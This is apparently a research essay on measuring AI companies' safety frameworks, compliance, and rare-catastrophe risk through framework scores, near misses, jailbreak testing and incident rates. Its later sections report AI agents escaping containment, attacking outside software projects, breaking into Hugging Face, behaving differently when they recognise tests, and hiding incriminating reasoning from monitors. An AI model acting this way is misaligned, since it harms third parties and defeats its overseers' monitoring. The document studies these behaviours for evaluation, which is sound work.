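The Brennan Center for Justice rated each pledge as met, partly met, or not met, and counted missing information as not met. Its method appendix, *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), attributes 65.5% of the "not met" ratings to reports that companies never submitted and the other 34.5% to pledges that companies left out of a report. All of the "not met" ratings therefore reflected missing information rather than evidence that a company had broken a pledge.

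More detail could also raise a rating without any change in conduct. In its update for the accord's website, Google wrote in general terms that it supported media literacy, and the Center rated its pledge on public education as partly met. In its letter to Warner, Google described election information panels, €25 million for media literacy and support for a fact-checking fund, and the Center rated the same pledge as met. The Center used each company's best rating from the three reports, which at least prevents one answer with little detail from deciding the result.

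The Center handled inapplicable promises better than Wang and colleagues did. ARM designs computer processors, so pledges to write rules for deceptive posts hardly apply to it. The Center marked those pledges as not applicable instead of giving ARM credit for them. The Center also recommended that signatories of future accords pay into a common fund for independent audits.

### Who published a framework after Seoul?

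Missing data is mostly not a problem in judging whether companies kept their promise to publish a safety framework, because a company that publishes nothing has broken the promise. By mid-March 2025, about a month after the deadline at the Paris summit, METR listed frameworks from eleven of the twenty signatories. Several companies had published within days of the summit, so the number at the deadline may have been slightly lower. Ten of the eleven were among the sixteen companies that originally signed at Seoul. METR has since added only NVIDIA, for a total of twelve.

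Even this count requires some judgement. xAI's framework was only a draft in March 2025, and METR did not count related documents that IBM and Samsung had published. Leaving out xAI's draft would give ten frameworks, or 50%, while keeping it and adding the IBM and Samsung documents would give thirteen, or 65%. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, also do not count the IBM and Samsung documents, and conclude that eight of the twenty signatories failed to honour the commitment. Some late signatories may have had little time to prepare. The UK government added names to its official page for the commitments, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), on 7 February 2025, the same month as the deadline.

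Compliance looks lower if a framework must also contain what the companies promised. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, said in a press release of 19 February 2025 that most of the original sixteen had not fully met the commitment. It included Meta among them, although Meta had published a framework that month. Both findings can be right because METR counted documents, whereas The Midas Project judged them against the full text of the commitment.

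Neither approach shows whether a developer follows its framework, and the vague wording that Stelling and colleagues criticise often prevents outsiders from finding out.

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese developers, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, pledged to assess the safety of their models before release. None of the three Chinese signatories of the Seoul commitments had published a framework when Zhang and colleagues wrote. They also cite a survey by Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation, which found that only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published the results of risk evaluations. Zhang and colleagues see this as a gap between commitments and practice. But the December pledge was to carry out assessments, which developers can do without publishing the results. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and the ability to carry out cyberattacks, but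 has not disclosed what it found. A study based on public documents would therefore give it a score of zero, the same as a company that had run no tests.

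## Would the frameworks keep risk acceptable if they were followed?

A framework is adequate if following it fully would keep risk acceptable. Even a perfect compliance record would not show that a framework is adequate, because the developer may have promised too little.

A framework's adequacy also differs from its effect on the developer. If a developer writes down excellent safeguards that it had already built, the framework is adequate but has changed nothing. A framework can also be effective but inadequate, as when a careless developer improves a great deal because of it but still leaves far too much risk.

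To judge whether a framework is adequate, a researcher has to estimate how well its safeguards would work and decide how much risk is acceptable. There is no agreed standard for acceptable risk, so each developer sets its own. A researcher who adopts the developer's standard may approve a framework that most people would consider reckless.

### A rubric for grading frameworks

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes seven criteria in three categories: effectiveness, adherence and assurance. Effectiveness here means adequacy, whereas Raustiala's use of the word involves a comparison with a counterfactual. Adherence is whether the company will follow the framework, and assurance is whether third parties can confirm that the framework is adequate and that the company will follow it.

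| Category | Criterion | What graders look for |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Credibility | A clear causal path from the measures to acceptable risk, evidence for it, and agreement among experts |
| Effectiveness | Robustness | Safety margins, overlapping methods, stress tests and regular revision |
| Adherence | Feasibility | Commitments the company can meet with its skills, time and money |
| Adherence | Compliance | Clear responsibility, incentives for staff, monitoring and oversight |
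| Adherence | Empowerment | Resources and autonomy for the people who implement the framework |
| Assurance | Transparency | Clear and complete commitments, with reasons for them |
| Assurance | External scrutiny | Expert reviews of the framework and audits of its implementation |

Credibility is the closest of these criteria to adequacy. To earn a high grade, a company would have to explain, for example, why a given level of security would stop a given kind of thief, ideally with evidence from controlled experiments. Expert agreement counts for less, because experts can be biased. Alaga and colleagues do not tie credibility to current best practice, and they acknowledge that the ideal framework might forbid training any frontier model until someone can formally verify that it is safe.

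Robustness means planning for the company to be wrong about the threats or its own tests. For instance, the company could apply safeguards before a model reaches a threshold, or use several methods so that the failure of one does not lead to disaster.

The adherence criteria ask graders to forecast whether a company will follow its framework. Under "compliance", graders consider whether the company has made specific people responsible for the framework, rewards them for following it and checks that they do. "Empowerment" covers dangers such as a product team that can overrule the safety staff. Because these grades are forecasts, a company could get a good one before it has had to keep any of its promises, or a bad one even if it has kept them all.

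A framework that would credibly keep risk acceptable may not be feasible to follow. For example, a company that promised not to train any models until it had a formal proof of safety might keep risk very low if it followed through, but competition would make that difficult.

Evaluators can grade each criterion from A to F. An A means that further improvement would be marginal and the company's effort clearly matches the stakes. Alaga and colleagues suggest collecting grades by surveying experts, preferably more than twenty, or through Delphi studies, in which experts compare their reasoning and can revise their grades. They also suggest audits, whose main advantage is access to confidential information and staff.

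The rubric is only a proposal. The grades in the paper's table are samples for five hypothetical frameworks, so they are not assessments of real companies.

Alaga and colleagues advise against a single overall grade, partly because the criteria are not equally important. They give the example of a framework with an F for credibility and robustness and an A for everything else, which they would not consider praiseworthy. Yet if an A is worth 4 points and an F is worth 0, its average is about 2.9, close to a B. For graders who do want one number, they suggest multiplying the categories:

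Overall = (w₁ × effectiveness) × (w₂ × adherence) × (w₃ × assurance)

When the category scores are multiplied together, a score near zero in one category drags down the total, as it should. The weights, w₁ to w₃, don't affect the ranking, because they multiply every framework's score by the same number. To make effectiveness count for more, a grader would have to change the formula, for example by squaring the effectiveness score.

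### How much risk would a framework remove?

A similar multiplication shows how adequacy and compliance combine. Assurance drops out, because a filter can block an attack whether or not outsiders are able to inspect it. Suppose that a framework covers 60% of the catastrophic risk from a developer's models, that the developer follows it 90% of the time, and that the safeguards stop 50% of what they cover. These numbers are invented. The share of the risk removed is

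0.60 × 0.90 × 0.50 = 0.27

or 27%. The developer could improve on this in several ways.

| Improvement | Calculation | Risk removed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 × 0.90 × 0.50 | 27% |
| Perfect compliance | 0.60 × 1.00 × 0.50 | 30% |
| Framework covers 90% of the risk | 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.50 | 40.5% |
| Safeguards stop 90% of what they cover | 0.60 × 0.90 × 0.90 | 48.6% |

Perfect compliance would add only three percentage points because compliance was already high. Wider coverage or stronger safeguards would add much more, but a study of compliance would not detect either improvement.

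With perfect compliance, 70% of the risk remains, so the framework is adequate only if that much risk is acceptable. If the chance of a catastrophe without safeguards were 1 in 1,000 per year, full compliance would reduce it to 7 in 10,000. A government that tolerates at most 1 in 10,000 would still have to call the framework inadequate.

The framework also may not have caused all of the 27% reduction in risk. If the developer would have removed 20% of the risk without a framework, the framework added only seven percentage points.

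The model holds only if the three factors are independent, which is unlikely. If the developer follows nine clauses out of ten, but the one it breaks deals with half of the covered risk, it removes 15% of the risk instead of 27%, although its compliance rate is still 90%. A developer may be especially tempted to break its most important clauses, because those are the ones that could delay a profitable AI model.

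Coverage can also affect compliance. If the developer widened its framework to cover 90% of the risk but had enough staff to follow it only 60% of the time, it would still remove 27% of the risk, the same as before. Attackers also complicate the calculation, because some of those stopped by a safeguard will switch to a method that the framework does not cover.

### Twelve frameworks and 65 criteria

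No published rating provides the numbers this calculation needs. The most detailed assessment of the frameworks is by Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management. They scored each of the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, such as whether the company defines, at least in words, the maximum risk it will accept in each area.

Scores run from 0%, for a practice the framework does not mention, to 100%, for one it sets out to the highest possible standard. A commitment worded "we may consider" scores lower than one worded "we will". One researcher did the initial scoring for three parts of each framework and another did it for the fourth, governance. Two more then checked all the scores for consistency. Stelling and colleagues weighted the criteria by importance within each part and gave the four parts equal weight.

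Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, just ahead of OpenAI at 33%. G42, an Abu Dhabi company, came third with 24%, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest, at 8%. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework. That is a reason to check G42's scores especially carefully, since a framework written with SaferAI's help may naturally contain what SaferAI looks for.

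| Part of risk management | Median | Highest score | Best provisions combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Treating risks with safeguards | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |

The last column shows what a company would score if it copied the best provision that any of the twelve had written for each criterion. It would score 54% across all four parts, three times the median. Copying would raise governance scores by far the most. Only Anthropic described in detail a role like an executive risk officer, and seven companies scored zero on internal audit.

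Stelling and colleagues call risk analysis the weakest area. It is weakest when judged by the best provisions or by the highest individual score, but the median score for identifying risks is one point lower than the median for risk analysis. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and none published probabilities or severity scores for the scenarios it had identified.

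These percentages measure the content of a document, so Anthropic's 34% does not mean its framework would remove 34% of the risk. Averaging the four parts can also hide a serious gap. xAI and NVIDIA both scored 16% overall, but xAI scored only 5% on safeguards and raised its average with higher scores on other parts. A company can't make up for missing safeguards by being good at identifying dangers.

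A high score would not show that a framework is adequate either, because Stelling and colleagues assessed whether the framework included a practice, not how good the practice was. A company could earn points for setting a capability threshold even if the threshold was too high to catch a dangerous model, or for promising an audit even if it chose auditors who knew little about AI. A low score is more informative, and Stelling and colleagues take it to mean that the framework, at face value, probably describes inadequate risk management.

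They also state that documents cannot show whether companies keep their commitments. Scoring the documents would underrate a company with careful staff but a thin document, and overrate one that ignored a detailed document. For example, xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. Publishing scores may make the problem worse, since it rewards companies for strong promises whether or not they intend to keep them.

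They answer that outsiders need independent audits to tell these cases apart, and that California's fines may bring practice closer to the text. They still defend scoring the documents, because they chose practices they think companies should describe publicly. This is a good reason to use the scores as a measure of accountability, but it doesn't make them a better measure of risk.

Later versions of the frameworks may well score differently. Stelling and colleagues assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which version 3.0 has since replaced. SaferAI revised its ratings in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

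Comparisons with SaferAI's earlier ratings need care because the evidence changed. In 2024, SaferAI scored all of a company's public documents, including research papers, and later it scored only the framework. Semafor, a news outlet, nevertheless reported that Meta had overtaken Google DeepMind since SaferAI "ran the same analysis" in October 2024, when Google DeepMind's score was twice as high. Some of Meta's improvement is probably real, because it published its framework between the two rounds, but the change of method would also have disadvantaged a company that had published a lot of research.

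### Do standards from aviation and nuclear power fit AI?

SaferAI borrowed most of its principles from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. In an early post, *Towards quantitative AI risk management*, it justified this by arguing that these industries had refined risk management over decades. The post also introduced a rating out of 5, on which every AI company scored well below the 4 points that SaferAI considered strong.

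The decades of experience are also the main reason to doubt that the principles transfer. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) compares five companies' frameworks with international standards. It describes such standards as the product of consensus and long practice, and says the responsible bodies update them every few years. AI developers have had far less time to learn what works, and Anthropic alone published nine versions of its policy in under three years.

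To meet the demand for an explicit limit on risk, with a probability and a severity, an AI developer would have to guess the yearly chance that someone uses its model to start a pandemic. An airline regulator, by contrast, can base such a number on millions of flights. The developer could raise its score by publishing a guess, but readers might then trust the number more than it deserved.

Stelling and colleagues accept that their benchmark is aspirational and that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They still think it is the right benchmark, because regulators and investors may expect the same assurance from AI companies as from other dangerous industries. They also argue that an explicit limit is useful even if it is uncertain, because outsiders can see when a company relaxes it. Without one, a company sets its limit implicitly through its choice of safeguards, and nobody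 can examine it.

They draw the opposite conclusion from the differences between AI and older industries, arguing that AI developers should plan further ahead than those industries did. Airlines became safer partly by learning from crashes, but an AI developer may not get to learn from its first catastrophe. A model might also hide its abilities during testing, which an aircraft engine cannot do.

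The combined score of 54% weakens the objection because AI companies have already written every provision counted in it. Impossible standards from outside the AI industry therefore can't explain the gap between 18% and 54%. However, a single company might not be able to carry out all of these provisions together, and they are easier to write than to follow. The objection is stronger for the remaining 46 points, where no AI company has fully met the standard.

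Stelling and colleagues suggest that closing the gap could make AI substantially safer, "assuming Framework quality correlates with risk reduction". That assumption is plausible, but they do not test it.

### What the AI Safety Index grades

For its latest index, from July 2026, the Future of Life Institute had seven outside experts grade nine companies. The experts included the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Robert Trager, who studies AI governance at Oxford. The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six domains. Each expert graded the companies on the domains they knew about and decided how much weight to give the indicators within a domain. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each domain, then averaged the six domain grades.

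Only one domain concerns the text of the frameworks, with four indicators that follow SaferAI's four parts.

| Company | Safety frameworks | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | C- | D+ |
| xAI | D | F |
| Z.ai | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- |
| DeepSeek | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI) and Alibaba Cloud have not published a framework, but reviewers gave them some credit for signing general safety commitments and having safety teams. So even the grade for frameworks does not depend only on a framework's text.

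The other domains cover very different things. For risk assessment, reviewers considered tests that companies had carried out rather than tests they had promised. For current harms, they considered safety benchmark results, lawsuits and military contracts. The information-sharing domain includes whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it would be safe and controllable, but a company might reject such a ban and still have an adequate framework.

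The overall grade therefore combines experts' judgements of text, conduct and policy positions. It may be useful as a general impression of a company, but it can't show whether the framework is adequate or whether the company follows it. The written comments are sometimes more helpful because reviewers judge adequacy directly in them. One reviewer called Anthropic's plan for reducing extreme risks "sensible but entirely inadequate". The institute also points out that xAI has no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a release decision, so a model could cross every threshold without any consequence.

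Most of the evidence is public. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes the institute's survey of the companies as a supplement to published policies, research and news reports. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered its 35 questions. Sixteen of the questions were about whistleblowing, and only nine were about safety practices, frameworks and teams. The reviewers chose their own weights, so the survey doesn't count for a fixed share of a grade. But answering it is one of the 37 indicators, so a company can gain credit by taking part.

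The institute acknowledges that it often can't tell poor transparency from poor practice. Wang and colleagues faced the same difficulty when a company published nothing. The institute also has to assume that official statements are true, and it did not try to assess how well companies protect their model weights because they rarely disclose enough about it.

### When graders disagree

Each of these methods depends on judgement. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable people could disagree over whether a passage deserves 25% or 50%. They revised their scores until few disagreements remained, which makes the results more consistent but hides how much the researchers disagreed at first. They published the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores, so a sceptical reader can check any of them.

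The Future of Life Institute keeps each panelist's grades confidential, so readers cannot tell whether a C means that the whole panel thought the company mediocre or that its members disagreed. Alaga and colleagues had suggested that surveys of this kind report the variance for each criterion.

Small differences in the index mean little. If seven reviewers graded a domain and one changed a B to a D, the company's average for that domain would fall by 0.29 points and its overall score by about 0.05. Z.ai, at 0.88, and Alibaba Cloud, at 0.87, are only 0.01 apart. The institute also gives OpenAI's score of 2.28 as a C in its table and a C+ in its text.

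Broad patterns are more reliable. SaferAI and the institute's reviewers both ranked Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks highest, and both found serious gaps in them. But their agreement is weaker confirmation than two independent assessments would provide, because the institute used SaferAI's indicators for this domain and drew on evidence SaferAI supplied, although its reviewers did their own grading.

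The two ratings rank Meta and Google DeepMind differently. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while the institute's reviewers preferred Google DeepMind's framework. AI Lab Watch, a project by Zach Stein-Perlman that also considers safety research and other practices, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues attribute such differences to their narrower focus on the text. Meta described its threat scenarios and its monitoring after release in more detail, while Google DeepMind used more discretionary wording. Someone deciding which company to trust would need to know whether Google DeepMind's practice is better than its wording, which reading the frameworks more closely would not show.

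## What can be measured when the harm to be prevented is rare?

A catastrophe would be the most direct evidence that a framework's safeguards had failed. Nobody has recorded an AI model causing the kind of catastrophe that the frameworks address, so the count is zero for both careful and careless developers. A count of zero provides only a little information, as a short calculation shows.

### What a clean record shows

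Suppose a developer releases n models, and each release has the same probability p of leading to a catastrophe. Suppose too that the releases are independent, so the outcome of one does not change the odds for another. The probability that all n pass without a catastrophe is then (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians look for the largest p at which a clean record would still occur 5% of the time:

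(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so np ≈ 3 and

p ≈ 3/n

If an event has not happened in n trials, the rule of three puts the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for its probability at about 3/n.

After thirty uneventful releases, the upper bound on the risk of a catastrophe is about 10% per release, far more than anyone would accept. To show that the risk is below 1 in 1,000, a developer would need about 3,000 uneventful releases, which would take 250 years at one release a month.

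Unlike the bound, a best guess at p requires an assumption about how likely each value of p was beforehand. If every value was equally likely, a formula from the mathematician Laplace gives 1/(n + 2), or about 3% after thirty releases. That figure depends heavily on a poor assumption, since hardly anyone thinks a 90% risk was as likely at the outset as a 1% risk.

A clean record is even less useful for judging whether a framework has reduced the risk. If each release carries a 1% risk of catastrophe, there is a 74% chance that thirty releases will pass without one. If a framework halves the risk, that chance rises to 86%. A researcher who saw no catastrophe in thirty releases could hardly tell whether the framework had halved the risk.

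### Why the next release may be different

Developers keep releasing more capable models, so a clean record for earlier models may be poor evidence about later ones. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tested successive OpenAI models on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt to take control of the network. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the test.

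The conditions favoured the models. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several of AISI's caveats: it had disabled the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching the network, and a configuration error gave the models more access than intended. Still, a dozen runs were enough to show that the ability was common under those conditions. The rule of three can also be applied to failures, so twelve successes in twelve runs imply a success rate of at least about 75%. Showing that a model can usually do something takes far fewer trials than showing that it almost never will.

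Releases are not independent either. A developer may use the same filters, training methods and test environments for many models, so one flaw can affect all of them. Anthropic found four incidents in which its models reached the open internet during security tests. All four occurred in tests built by the same outside partner, whose setup was misconfigured. If thirty releases rely on one filter that nobody has seriously attacked, they may provide little more evidence about that filter than a single release would.

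### Do small accidents predict large ones?

Chemical and nuclear plants also have to manage disasters too rare to count, and their engineers have long studied smaller events for guidance. In 1931, Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an insurance company, claimed that for every major injury at work there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents with no injury. If that ratio were stable, a plant could estimate its risk of a disaster from its many small mishaps. But Heinrich's ratio combines accidents with different causes, and a plant can prevent falls without reducing its risk of an explosion.

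The explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in March 2005, which killed 15 people and injured 180, is evidence both for and against counting minor events. BP had treated improving personal injury rates as a sign that the plant was safe, though these rates mostly reflected everyday accidents. Other minor events had been much more informative. The US Chemical Safety Board found that the unit where the explosion happened had already had eight serious releases of flammable material, and that liquid had risen too high in the tower involved during most earlier start-ups.

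The nuclear industry had a similar warning in 1977. A relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at low power, and they found the problem in time. Eighteen months later, a stuck valve and the same mistake led to the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island.

These cases suggest that a minor event is informative when it shares a causal path with the disaster. But investigators picked out these warnings after the accidents. To know how well such events predict disasters, a researcher would also have to count the plants that had similar warnings but no disaster.

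The US nuclear regulator counts serious events and estimates how likely each one was to damage the reactor core. If a set of plants had five such events in a year, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of core damage, the expected number of accidents that year would be 0.005, a rate of one every 200 years. These estimates require detailed models of how pumps, valves and operators fail. Nobody has a comparable model for AI, so researchers can count near misses but have no established way to calculate how likely each was to lead to a catastrophe.

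### What could a study measure instead?

Five measures are realistic substitutes for a count of catastrophes, but the evidence linking them to catastrophe varies.

| Measure | Link to catastrophe | Support for the link |
|---|---|---|
| Near misses | The same chain of events could go further next time | Good examples from other industries, but no reliable odds for AI |
| Failures of containment | A model acting against its developer's wishes would probably need to get beyond the systems it may use | Follows from the threat, but says little about misuse by customers |
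| Safeguards under independent test | Someone who wants a model's help with a weapon must first get past its filters | Plausible, but weaker if other models offer the same help |
| Security tests | A thief who has the model's weights can remove its safeguards | Strong for the risk of theft, uncertain for what follows |
| Time from detection to correction | A problem that lasts longer can do more damage | Strong for harm that builds up, weak for harm that is sudden or irreversible |

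### Near misses and failures of containment

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a near miss that AISI itself had in July 2026. It was comparing two simulated networks by having seven models attack them across 122 runs. In ten of those runs, the agents (models that work through a task on their own) acted against real people and organisations on the internet, and AISI counted 19 such actions in total.

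| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 (8%) | 19 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project, but the project's maintainer rejected it. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance. The incident can therefore reasonably be called a near miss.

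The rates in the table are weak evidence about how the models behave elsewhere. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. The task was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made it look impossible to solve within the rules. The runs were also not independent, because some agents found and used accounts that earlier agents had left behind. The other five models had no incidents, but they averaged only about nine runs each, which is too few to rule out frequent misbehavior. A model with a 25% chance of misbehaving in each run would still have about a 7% chance of completing nine runs without an incident.

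The agents acted outside AISI's intended limits, but they did not escape containment, because AISI had given them internet access. OpenAI distinguishes this case from tests by Irregular, a security contractor, in which a configuration error gave models internet access they were not supposed to have. Charnock and colleagues describe a third kind of case, in which OpenAI's own models got around restrictions on internet access and broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

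A study that counted every time a model reached the internet would treat these three cases as the same. The Hugging Face break-in is the most direct evidence that a model can defeat its containment. Irregular's error is better evidence of how carefully people set up a test, and AISI's case is better evidence of which permissions they considered safe. All three could lead to harm, but they need different corrections.

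### How hard are the safeguards to defeat?

AISI measures protection against misuse by how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules. This time rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, about a 40-fold increase, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. But every system AISI tested was still vulnerable, and protection varied between companies.

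This is one of the more useful measures, because it comes from independent testers and concerns a step that a malicious user would have to take. But a large relative improvement can still leave only a modest obstacle. If a jailbreak had taken ten minutes to find, a 40-fold increase would raise that to less than seven hours. That could deter an impatient amateur, but probably not a well-funded group planning for months.

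The time needed to find a jailbreak also depends on the methods that testers know. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated technique that finds universal jailbreaks in the best-defended systems. A new technique can make an unchanged safeguard easier to defeat, so testers should try current methods on older models too. Otherwise, a researcher might mistake a change in the attackers' skill for a change in the safeguards.

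Developers also publish their own figures. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in tests of attempts to get prohibited help with cyberattacks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a substantial improvement, but an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 59% of the time. This is only an illustration, because real attempts are not independent and OpenAI has further safeguards, such as monitoring accounts. The system card accounts for repeated attempts in another set of tests, where a model passes only if it resists every attack in a series.

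None of these figures measures how much a safeguard reduces the risk of a catastrophe, which also depends on whether the model's answers would help someone build a weapon.

### Security tests and response times

Security tests are most informative when the testers break in, because a failed attempt shows only that those testers did not find a way in with the skills and time they had. Charnock and colleagues report that METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Fixing them would make Anthropic safer, but a simple count of vulnerabilities found would make it look worse than a company that nobody had tested.

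The results also go out of date quickly. A network that withstood GPT-5.6 Sol would not necessarily withstand Astra. Engadget reports that, after the Zero Energy results, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to treat cyber-risk assessments from 2025 or earlier as outdated. A study should therefore record which human or model attacker a developer's defences resisted, and when.

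Response time can make an incident seem better handled than it was if it is measured from the first alert rather than from when the behaviour began. AISI contained its July incident within about an hour of the first alert. But the behaviour had begun on 25 July and the alert came on the 28th, so the agents had been acting outside their limits for up to three days. Fixing the underlying weaknesses took much longer and was still unfinished on 1 October, about nine weeks after the alert, when AISI published an update on its security changes and the remaining work.

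Evaluators comparing organisations should record the time from the start of a problem to its detection, from detection to containment, and from containment to a lasting correction. Even a fast response may be too late if a developer has already published a model's weights or someone has already learned how to make a weapon.

### When two tests disagree about the same models

Evaluators can also simulate a situation and measure how often a model does something it should not. This approach has produced opposite rankings of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

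In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) built 100 scenarios at AISI based on recent incidents. Each model had to solve a difficult security challenge after earlier attempts had failed. Other AI models simulated the internet, and the researchers switched off Astra's cyber filters. Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outside software project in 29% of runs, Sol in 6%, and the older GPT-5.5 in none, although GPT-5.5 faced fewer scenarios. Some runs stopped before the model had finished, so longer runs might have produced higher rates.

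OpenAI instead simulated more than 54,000 tasks that its staff had given to its coding tool, and recorded 34 flags for more serious misbehaviour by Astra and 73 by Sol, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. Astra therefore had about half as many flags as Sol in OpenAI's test, although it did more than four times worse than Sol in AISI's.

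| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| AISI: attempts to deliver malicious code, per 100 runs | 6 | 29 |
| OpenAI: more serious flags, per 10,000 tasks | 13 | 6 |

Both results can be right. OpenAI sampled everyday work, while Souly and colleagues designed their scenarios to bring out the behaviour they studied. Astra may behave better than Sol in most situations and worse on hard tasks that give it an incentive to break the rules. OpenAI's rate may be more relevant to someone who uses the model to write code. AISI's result deserves more attention in a study of catastrophic risk, because a catastrophe may begin in a rare and difficult situation. But AISI's result doesn't estimate how often Astra would attack someone in ordinary use.

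Small changes to the instructions can also affect how often a model misbehaves. Souly and colleagues took the ten scenarios in which Astra had misbehaved most often and added a sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. Astra then took unsanctioned actions against outside targets in 4 of 49 runs, down from 26 of 50. Comparisons between models are therefore fair only if the models receive the same instructions.

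Models may also behave differently when they detect a test, which can distort results in either direction. Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous abilities could go unnoticed as models get better at telling tests from real use. Souly and colleagues think some of Astra's misbehaviour may have occurred because it recognised that it was in a simulation, where nobody could get hurt. By contrast, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that Anthropic's newer models more often recognised that they might be in a test, and generally did not attack when they did. A lower measured rate of misbehaviour may therefore mean that a model has become safer, or only that it has become better at noticing tests.

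Evaluators cannot rely only on asking a model what it considers acceptable, because it may still do things it says are unacceptable. Järviniemi and colleagues recreated the July incident in a simulation and added more and more evidence that the target was a real person. When they asked Mythos 5 directly, it increasingly said that an attack would cause harm and was out of scope. When they let it continue with the task, it attacked in every run, even after 16 such additions. It stopped in most runs only when they also explicitly told it not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25.

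### Why a rising count can be good news

The number of recorded incidents can rise because a developer monitors more closely. Suppose that ten serious incidents occur in one year and the developer's monitoring catches two. The next year, six occur, but better monitoring catches five. The recorded count has more than doubled, although the true number has fallen by 40%. A researcher who penalised the developer for the higher count would give it a reason to stop looking for incidents.

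A partial remedy is to search old records with the new method. After its incidents, Anthropic scanned past test transcripts for signs of internet access and used Claude to review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. Knowing the size of the search makes this result much more informative than the count alone. But Claude is Anthropic's own model, and outsiders would need to test how many serious cases such a review misses.

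Monitoring can also get worse. OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, the written reasoning that a model produces as it works. A monitor that relies on this reasoning could raise fewer alarms even if the model behaves no better. Regular tests with planted examples of misbehaviour would show whether the monitor still catches the same share.

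### What to divide by

As people use AI more, incidents may increase even if each use becomes safer. If incidents double from 10 to 20 while the number of tasks rises from one million to four million, the rate per task falls by half. The rate is better for judging a developer's safeguards, but the public is still exposed to twice as many incidents. A study of risk should report both the number of incidents and the rate per task.

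The denominator of an incident rate needs to be chosen with some care. An agent has more opportunities to misbehave in a two-day run than in a five-minute task, so a rate per run can rise simply because runs become longer. Hours of work or actions taken may be fairer units for agents. For a risk such as theft of a model's weights, it makes more sense to count the months during which a thief could have tried.

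Researchers also have to agree on what counts as one incident. The AI Incident Database's *Supply chains* page lists AISI's July case as a single incident, while AISI counted ten runs and 19 actions. The OECD's monitor of AI incidents and hazards includes *OpenAI Deploys GPT-6 Astra Amid Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026), even though that entry reports no harm from the launch. Each choice can be useful, but adding up entries from different databases would mix near misses, possible dangers and actual harm.

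### When the measure becomes a target

Once a developer knows which number outsiders will judge it by, it has a reason to improve that number in the easiest way. It could train a model on scenarios that resemble a published test, define "serious" more narrowly, or run fewer of the tests that tend to go badly. Adding one sentence to the instructions greatly reduced Astra's unsanctioned actions, so a developer that chose the wording of its own test could improve its score without improving the model.

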